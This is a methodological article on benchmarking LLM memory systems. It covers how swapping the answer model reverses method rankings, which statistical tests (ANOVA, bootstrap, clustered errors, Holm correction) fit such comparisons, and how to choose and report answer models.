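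Every memory system used GPT-4o-mini for its own processing, but it stored the answers that the answer model had given. Changing the answer model therefore changed the stored text too. The researchers ran each combination three times, for 1,440 runs in total. The table gives the average share of steps completed (per cent):

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 17.8 | 30.6 | 22.9 |
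| Mem0 | 34.3 | 37.8 | 22.8 |
| Hindsight | 30.3 | 37.5 | 25.6 |
| Acontext | 20.4 | 34.4 | 23.3 |

The researchers first averaged the three runs of each task. This gave them a sample size of 40 tasks per combination rather than 120 runs, since runs of the same task are not independent. They then tested for an interaction between memory system and answer model with a single analysis of variance across all four conditions and all three models. The F statistic compares how much the gaps between conditions change across answer models with how much those changes vary from task to task. The result was F(6, 234) = 4.19, p = 0.0018.

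The interaction between memory and answer model is well supported, but it comes mainly from the large gains with GPT-5.5. As the table shows, Mem0 added 16.5 points over no memory with GPT-5.5, 7.2 with Opus and none with Gemini, while Hindsight added 12.5, 6.9 and 2.6. The gains with GPT-5.5 and Opus were significant after correction, though Hindsight's gain with Opus only barely. Neither method produced a significant gain with Gemini. Without GPT-5.5 in the analysis, the interaction is no longer significant (p = 0.23).

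In the table, Mem0 leads Hindsight by 4 points with GPT-5.5 and trails it by 2.8 with Gemini. The F test does not show that this reversal is real, because it covers all the gaps together, including the large ones between memory and no memory. The paper does not directly test Mem0 against Hindsight on this measure. Its published effect sizes imply standard errors of about 3.4 and 3.2 points for the two systems' gains with GPT-5.5. Mem0's 4-point lead then has a standard error of 4.7 points if the gains are independent, or 3.3 if their correlation is 0.5. Either way, the lead is at most 1.2 standard errors from zero, below the 1.645 that the sign-change test requires. With Gemini, neither system differs reliably from having no memory, so there is little reason to trust their order.

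A technical fault further weakens the evidence for the reversal between Mem0 and Hindsight. In all 120 runs of Hindsight with GPT-5.5, the connecting software used its own simple word-overlap search at least once. The logs do not record what triggered this, so the 30.3 may understate or overstate what Hindsight can do with GPT-5.5. The interaction remained significant (p below 0.001) when the researchers repeated the analysis without Hindsight, so the main finding does not depend on the affected runs.

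### Bootstrap reversal rates

The bootstrap uses resampling instead of a formula to estimate how stable a ranking is. The researcher draws *n* questions at random from the *n* in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn question keeps its scores for every method and answer model. The researcher recomputes the gaps between methods, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often method A leads with one answer model and trails with the other.

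A reversal can appear in most resamples and still fail the sign-change test at the 5% level. In the example with leads of +2 and −2, about 85% of the resamples would show the reversal if the two gaps were independent, but the test gives p = 0.08. Passing at the 5% level corresponds to a share of about 90%.

The share also depends on what counts as a reversal. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six language models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using 12 differently worded judge prompts. The wording strongly affected the scores. The judge marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the prompt. The models' ranking changed much less, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between prompts.

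Zhang then resampled the requests 1,000 times and counted a pair of models as reversed if at least two of the 12 prompts disagreed about their order. The table sets these rates beside the number of prompts that reversed the pair's usual order in the original scores:

| Pair | Resamples with a reversal (%) | Prompts that reversed the order, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6 | 2 (and 1 tie) |
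| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8 | 0 (and 1 tie) |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5 | 0 (and 1 tie) |
| DeepSeek V3 and any other | 1.0 or less | 0 |

Reversals were most frequent among the middle-ranked models, whose scores were close together, and DeepSeek came last with every prompt. Zhang also calls MiniMax's position as the safest model stable, but its 51.5% reversal rate against GPT-4.1 does not fit that description. The high rates partly reflect the lenient rule. The 12 prompts form 66 pairs, and a resample counts as a reversal if the two prompts in any one pair disagree on the order. GPT-4.1 and Kimi never changed order in the original scores, yet their rate is above 50%. Researchers who use such a rate should state the rule and the number of prompts or answer models that support each order.

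Zhang's resampling covers only the choice of requests, so a second set of answers or another judge could change the order further. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated that standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in two tasks where a language model marks text. Adding questions narrows the reported interval but does not reduce the error from the judge and the prompt. Measuring that error requires repeating the comparison with other judges and prompts.

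### Questions that share a conversation

The formulas for single questions all assume that the questions are independent. That is reasonable for LongMemEval-S, where each question has its own history, but not for LoCoMo, where many questions share each of the ten conversations. If the construction model confuses the two speakers in one conversation, the system may get dozens of questions wrong at once.

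Suppose A and B answer 2,000 questions, 200 on each of ten conversations, and their scores differ on 10% of the questions. A's lead in the ten conversations is +8, +6, −3, +5, −4, +7, 0, +6, −5 and 0 points, an average of 2. Treating the questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.4, which suggests a clear win for A even though A led in only five of the ten conversations.

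Miller gives a formula that groups the questions. If *S*_c is the sum, over the questions in conversation *c*, of each question's difference minus the average gap, then

SE = √(Σ *S*_c²) / *n*

Here it gives 1.5 points, which is twice as large, and the interval now includes zero. In Miller's data, grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

Ten conversations are also few for this formula. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that both grouped standard errors and bootstraps that resample whole groups understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. An exact alternative is to flip the signs of the ten leads in all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ways and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. In the example, this happens in a quarter of the cases, so p = 0.25. To test an interaction, the researcher does the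 same with each conversation's difference of differences.

### Many comparisons at once

A large table offers many chances to find something by luck. The eleven memory systems that He and colleagues ranked on three backbones make 55 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level with one backbone would give two or three significant gaps on average, even if all eleven were equal. The most striking reversal in such a table can also be due to chance.

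Holm's correction is the usual remedy. The researcher sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, never letting a corrected value fall below the one before it. The software package *evalci* (2026) does this for every pair automatically. *MINDSET* (2026) shows the correction at work on LoCoMo. It compares a memory system with five others on word overlap, treating each conversation as one unit:

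| Compared with | p | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| MemoryBank | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Nemori | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| Plain retrieval | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| LightMem | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The smallest p-value, 0.00195 before rounding, is 2/1,024. The sign-flipping test cannot go lower with ten conversations, even when one method wins all ten by a large margin. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, so a researcher who tested all 55 pairs of eleven systems on LoCoMo would get at least 0.11 and could never find a significant difference. A difference can reach significance at the 0.05 level only if there are at most 25 comparisons, so researchers have to choose which pairs to test before they see the scores.

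## Choosing the answer models and reporting the results

The choice of answer models can decide which method comes first, so researchers should choose the models by a rule written down before the test. Otherwise they can easily keep the models that favour one method and drop the others as unsuitable.

### A rule for choosing the models

Three answer models are enough for most comparisons:

1. the model that the finished system will use (the deployment model)
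2. a clearly weaker model
3. a clearly stronger model

The three answer models should come from at least two families, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Results with the deployment model show which method to adopt now, and results with the other two show whether the ranking would change after a move to a cheaper or better model. A research paper that isn't about a particular system can use a model that many of its readers use in place of the deployment model.

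Researchers have to measure which answer model is stronger on the benchmark they are using, because a model's reputation can be misleading. *OmniMemBench* (2026), which tests memory for text and other media, kept the stored and retrieved content fixed and replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the answer model. Pro scored lower with all 13 memory configurations, by 0.8 to 9.9 points.

A simple way to compare candidate models is to score each one on the development questions, giving it only the right passages. By this measure, the three models that He and colleagues used are well spaced on LongMemEval-S, with gaps of about 11 and 8 points.

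That score measures reading, and a model that reads well may still build a poor store. *MemCode* (2026) uses one model both to write the memory and to answer the questions. GPT-4o-mini beat Qwen3-30B in several settings, although Qwen3-30B is newer and generally stronger. The researchers explain that a wordier model fills the store with more entries, and because the answer prompt holds only a fixed number of them, the selected evidence is noisier. A researcher who replaces the model in both roles therefore has to test the models at writing memory as well as at answering.

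Testing with several models from one developer is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. *Omni-SimpleMem* (2026) reports its system's lead on LoCoMo with five models, more than most papers use, but all five are from OpenAI. The lead may well hold with other model families, but the experiment did not test them.

### Screening out models that cannot separate the methods

The two extra runs, one with no retrieved text to find the floor and one with only the right passages to find the ceiling, should use the development questions and come before the main test. With no retrieved text, the three models He and colleagues tested on LongMemEval-S scored 9.0%, 9.0% and 17.6%, which leaves 64 to 76 points between floor and ceiling for the methods to differ.

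The researcher also has to check where the methods fall within that range. With all three models, two-round plain retrieval came within 1 to 3 points of the score the models got when given the right passages. LongMemEval-S can therefore show that a memory system is worse than this baseline, but it can hardly show that one is better. A harder set of questions would help, but a different answer model would not help much.

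When almost every run fails, a change of measure is sometimes enough to rank the methods. In the shopping tasks of *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, the share of runs that completed all six steps of a task was 1.4% with Mem0, 0.8% with Hindsight, and zero with Acontext and with no memory. These rates were too low to rank the methods, so the researchers used the share of steps completed as their main measure.

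If the deployment model fails the screen, the researcher should still keep it and report the result. When every method scores close to the ceiling with that model, the cheapest is probably good enough for that use, but the test provides little evidence about which method is best in general.

### What the extra models cost

Once the researcher has saved the text that each method retrieved, testing another answer model requires only new answering and judging calls. *Mnemon* (Wang, 2026) gives the list price of GPT-4.1-mini as $0.40 per million input tokens. At that price, answering 500 questions with each of three methods, at 2,000 retrieved tokens per question, costs $1.20 in input. Putting the full LongMemEval-S history of about 115,000 tokens in the prompt for the same questions costs $23. With an expensive model, it usually makes sense to run the full-history baseline on only a sample of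 the questions.

When the answer model writes its own search queries, saved retrieved text is not enough to test a new model, because each model has to run its own searches. Ding and Wu treated systems without a separate retrieval function as complete products and documented them separately. This separation is right because a researcher cannot change the answer model in these systems while holding the retrieved text fixed.

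### When the budget allows two models

One of the two answer models should be the deployment model. The other should be the model the system is most likely to switch to, preferably from another family. This is usually a stronger model, or a cheaper one if the system already runs on the best available model.

A researcher can also save money by giving the second model fewer questions, but this weakens the check considerably. Wang and colleagues tested their two extra answer models on 315 of their 1,522 questions. Under the assumptions of the previous section, the smallest detectable change in the gap between two methods is about 5.6 points with 500 questions, about 7 points with 315, and about 14 points with 77, the size of one check in *SocialMemBench* (2026), a test of memory for group conversations. Small samples can show that the broad order of methods holds, but not that two methods with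 close scores keep their order.

It is usually better to run the second model on all the questions with fewer methods. Plain retrieval and the leading methods should be kept. A method that trails by 25 points with the deployment model can be dropped if the retrieved text is fixed, since no gap shifted by more than 16 points in Ding and Wu's swap. Dropping it is less safe when the answer model does its own searching, as gaps in *IFCMemoryBench* moved by up to 30 points.

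### The case for one small fixed model

Many papers use a single small answer model on purpose. *SocialMemBench* used GPT-4o-mini throughout, on the grounds that most deployed memory systems run on smaller models and that a common answer model separates the effect of memory from that of reasoning ability. A small model also makes the test cheap enough for other researchers to repeat, and it leaves more room for scores to improve than a strong model that answers almost everything correctly.

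The cost argument is weak once the retrieved text is on disk. The headroom argument supports a model with a wide gap between its two screening scores, and that may not be the smallest model.

Repeatability depends more on who controls the model than on its size. According to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*, OpenAI will remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini from its own API on December 11, 2026, after which requests for that version will return an error. OpenAI advises that software relying on its models may need occasional updates. This is reasonable for a product, but it prevents researchers from repeating an experiment exactly. A model with downloadable weights avoids the problem. If researchers use a hosted model, others can still repeat the judging from the saved texts and answers.

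The main reason to use several answer models is that a single model usually gets the broad order of the methods right but swaps some neighbours. *EvalMem* (2026) compared seven memory systems on three data sets with three answer models. For any two answer models on the same data set, Spearman's rho between their rankings was between 0.929 and 0.964. With seven systems and no ties, 0.964 means that one pair of neighbours changed places and 0.929 means that two separate pairs did, so every change of answer model altered the ranking.

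A single small model is therefore sensible for developing a method, when the researcher compares many versions and needs quick, cheap results. A claim that one method beats another needs testing with the other models as well, at least for the leading methods. *SocialMemBench* did roughly this, following its main test with GPT-4o-mini by having Gemini 2.5 Flash answer from the same stored memory. With either model, no memory system matched retrieval from the uncompressed conversation, so that conclusion did not depend on the small model.

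### What to report

No agreed format exists for such a report. Early in 2026, a US standards agency asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark evaluations. Its announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The following template uses an invented study. It starts with the settings:

| Setting | Entry in the invented study |
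|---|---|
| Questions | 500, each with its own history; 100 others for development |
| Answer models | exact version, date of the run, temperature and reasoning setting for each of the three |
| Stores | built once with the deployment model; version and construction prompt published |
| Retrieval budget | 2,000 tokens per question on average for every method |
| Answer prompt | one shared prompt, printed in full |
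| Judge | exact version and prompt; agreement with human marks for each method |
| Main comparison, named in advance | extracted facts against plain retrieval |

The results table covers every method with every answer model. It includes the two screening runs and each method's gap to plain retrieval, with a 95% interval. These intervals assume that a method and plain retrieval get different marks on 16% of the questions.

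| | Small model | Deployment model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Only the right passages | 74.0 | 86.0 | 93.0 |
| Plain retrieval | 61.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 |
| Extracted facts | 68.0 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| *Gap to plain retrieval* | +7.0 (3.5 to 10.5) | +2.0 (−1.5 to 5.5) | −4.0 (−7.5 to −0.5) |
| Graph | 52.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| *Gap to plain retrieval* | −9.0 (−12.4 to −5.6) | −8.0 (−11.4 to −4.6) | −7.0 (−10.5 to −3.5) |

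The last table sorts pairs of methods into three groups. A pair "holds" if the same method leads with every answer model and every interval excludes zero. It "reverses" if it passes the sign-change test from the previous section. Any other pair is undecided.

| Pair | Gaps with the three models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval and graph | +9, +8, +7 | holds |
| Facts and plain retrieval | +7, +2, −4 | reverses (p = 0.03) |
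| Facts and graph | +16, +10, +3 | undecided, because the last interval includes zero |

These numbers support this claim: "On these questions, with 2,000 tokens of text, extracted facts scored higher than plain retrieval with the small model and lower with the strong model. With the deployment model, the test did not detect a difference between the two methods."

These results do not support the claim that extracted facts beat plain retrieval, even though facts lead by 1.7 points when averaged across the three models. That average describes a system that sends a third of its questions to each model, which nobody plans to build. The results also do not show that facts help small models in general, because the study included only one.

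*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* shows how average results can differ from results for each model. Mem0 added 7.9 points over no memory on average across the three answer models, but the gain was twice as large with GPT-5.5, and there was none with Gemini. Acontext's average gain of 2.3 points was statistically significant, while its gain with each single model was not. Averaging helped to detect this small effect, but the average doesn't show whether to expect it with a particular model. The researchers published both sets of numbers, along with the model versions and prompts.

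### Questions for a reader of a published comparison

| Question | Reason |
|---|---|
| Did every method use the same answer model? | A newer model can supply the whole lead |
| Did the researchers run the rival methods or copy their scores? | Copied scores often come with another judge, prompt or budget |
| How many answer models, from how many families, and is one close to mine? | The order of close methods often changes with the model |
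| Is plain retrieval in the table, with as much text as the rest? | Many memory systems do not beat it |
| Is the lead larger than its interval and larger than the difference between repeated runs? | Small leads often vanish on a rerun |
| Did anyone choose the best model, run or answer after seeing the scores? | Choosing afterwards raises the score of whoever gets the choice |
| Do the category scores add up to the total? | Mislabelled categories can create false strengths and weaknesses |

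### One answer model and nine configurations

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, asked whether it matters more how a system stores memories or how it retrieves them. They combined three ways of storing LoCoMo conversations with three ways of searching them. GPT-5-mini answered all 1,540 questions from the top five items. The table shows their accuracy figures and the spread in each row and column:

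| | Embedding search | BM25 | Both, reranked by GPT-5.2 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks of three turns | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 | 21.9 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 | 27.9 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 | 10.6 |
| Spread | 7.8 | 13.3 | 7.8 | |

Yuan and colleagues report that the retrieval method shifts accuracy by 14 to 23 points and the storage method by 3 to 8, but the ranges in their table are 10.6 to 27.9 and 7.8 to 13.3. Retrieval still matters more on average, since average accuracy differs by 20 points between retrieval methods and by 6 between storage methods.

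That conclusion depends on BM25, though. Without the BM25 column, the choice of retrieval method changes the score by 3 to 5 points and the choice of storage method changes it by 7.8, so storage matters more. Summaries beat raw chunks by 3.5 points with BM25 but trail them by 7.8 with either of the other retrieval methods.

The spreads do support the narrower claim that BM25 alone was worse than embedding search for all three stores, by 7 to 23 points, when GPT-5-mini read five items from a LoCoMo conversation. They do not show how large either effect would be with another answer model. GPT-5-mini misused retrieved evidence on only 4% to 8% of the questions, so almost all the differences came from whether the search found the evidence. A model that reads less well could change the results, particularly because five summaries of whole sessions contain far more text than five single facts.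 Yuan and colleagues list the single model, benchmark and budget as limits.

### Two protocols kept apart

*SmartSearch* searches the raw conversation with keywords and then reranks the results. It keeps its two LoCoMo procedures separate because its researchers found the published scores incompatible. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini answers the questions and judges the answers, using a seven-step judge prompt. In the second, GPT-4o-mini does both, and the judge marks each answer right or wrong.

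| | GPT-4.1-mini procedure | GPT-4o-mini procedure |
|---|---|---|
| SmartSearch | 93.5 | 91.9 |
| Best other memory system | 92.3 (EverMemOS) | 86.3 (Memora) |
| Full history | 91.2 | 77.1 |

The full history scores 14 points higher under the first procedure than under the second, while SmartSearch scores less than 2 points higher. SmartSearch leads the full history by 2.3 points under the first procedure and by 14.8 under the second. Comparing SmartSearch's 91.9 from the second column with EverMemOS's 92.3 from the first would put EverMemOS ahead, although SmartSearch leads when both use the first procedure.

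Even with separate columns, the ranking within each column is uncertain because the researchers copied the competing methods' scores from other papers and the lead over EverMemOS is about 18 questions out of 1,540.

The scores by question type contain an error. Under the first procedure, the paper gives SmartSearch 91.1% on single-hop questions, 91.3% on multi-hop, 80.2% on temporal and 96.7% on open-domain. Weighted by LoCoMo's 841, 282, 321 and 96 questions of these types, the scores average 89.2%, not the reported total of 93.5%. They average 93.5% if they belong to multi-hop, temporal, open-domain and single-hop questions, in that order, which is the order of the numbered categories in the data file. The same reordering reproduces the total under the second procedure.

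The paper concludes that SmartSearch is more than 20 points ahead of all competitors on open-domain questions and weak on temporal ones. With the labels corrected, SmartSearch leads EverMemOS by 9 points on open-domain questions and is no longer weak on temporal ones, where it leads by almost 2.

### A better model for one side

Wang's Mnemon stores conversations as raw, dated records. A language model plans the searches and writes the answers, while the decision model Jev judges the records. Mnemon scored 83.8% on LongMemEval-S with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, and 93.4% under the same judge with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which reasons before it answers. The gain was 9.6 points, with an interval of 6.3 to 12.9.

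This supports the claim that Mnemon's stored records contain more than GPT-4.1-mini could use, especially for questions that require counting or date arithmetic. It does not isolate the effect of better answering, because DeepSeek also planned the searches. The same upgrade added only 1.1 points on LoCoMo, where Mnemon already scored 91.7%.

The comparison with other systems is less secure:

| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini answers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answers |
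|---|---|---|
| Mnemon | 83.8 | 93.4 |
| MemOS | 89.2 | not run |

Mnemon trails MemOS by 5.4 points in the only column with scores for both. Wang reports that the upgraded Mnemon matches or passes MemOS on five of the six question types, but MemOS would probably gain from a better answer model too. The MemOS score also comes from a different judge, in a re-evaluation of 14 systems by MemTensor, the company behind MemOS. Wang includes the upgraded Mnemon in a table of the best published results, which were obtained with whatever models their developers used, and warns that the table ranks claims, not systems. The paper's summary nevertheless describes the result as on par with the best published ones.

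Another comparison in the same paper is much stronger. Wang ran a rival method, Jev-Mem, with the same answer model, questions and judges. By default, Jev-Mem's published test program generates three answers and picks one by comparing them with the reference answer, which no real user could do, so Wang turned this off. On LoCoMo, Mnemon correctly answered 166 questions that Jev-Mem got wrong, and Jev-Mem correctly answered 53 that Mnemon got wrong, a lead of 7.3 points for Mnemon. This lead is well established for GPT-4.1-mini but untested for other answer models.

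### Copied scores and chosen models

A developer's score can differ greatly from an outside one. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks 2026* (2026) gives 94.4% for Mem0 on LongMemEval. Wang's table lists GPT-5 as both the answer model and the judge for that score, with about 7,000 tokens of memories. MemTensor measured 56.0% with GPT-4.1-mini answering from about 900 tokens. The 38-point gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences, and neither score shows how Mem0 would perform under the other's settings.

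Copying published scores can also favour the rival methods. In *Uni-Mem* (2026), the researchers tested the published version of Memory-R2 on LoCoMo with a judge prompt modelled on Mem0's. It scored 71.3%, against 81.0% in the original paper, and they attribute the drop to the judge prompt. They copied most of the other rivals' scores from the Memory-R2 paper, so those scores probably benefit from its more lenient judging. The researchers call them reference points, not controlled comparisons.

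Daftari, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognis*, tested their memory system on LongMemEval with eight answer models. They report a lead of 10.8 points over SuperMemory, 92.4% to 81.6%. Cognis scored 92.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, its best result of the eight, while SuperMemory's score comes from GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1, Cognis scored 87.2%, a lead of 5.6 points. Cognis scored above 81.6% with all eight models, which is evidence that its performance does not depend on one particular model. These results do not show whether its lead over SuperMemory would persist with the other models, because SuperMemory ran only with GPT-4.1.

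*Mnemis* (2026) avoids this problem. The researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini in both their memory system and the rival methods. Their system and the rivals all improved, and the researchers credited the gain to the model, not their method.
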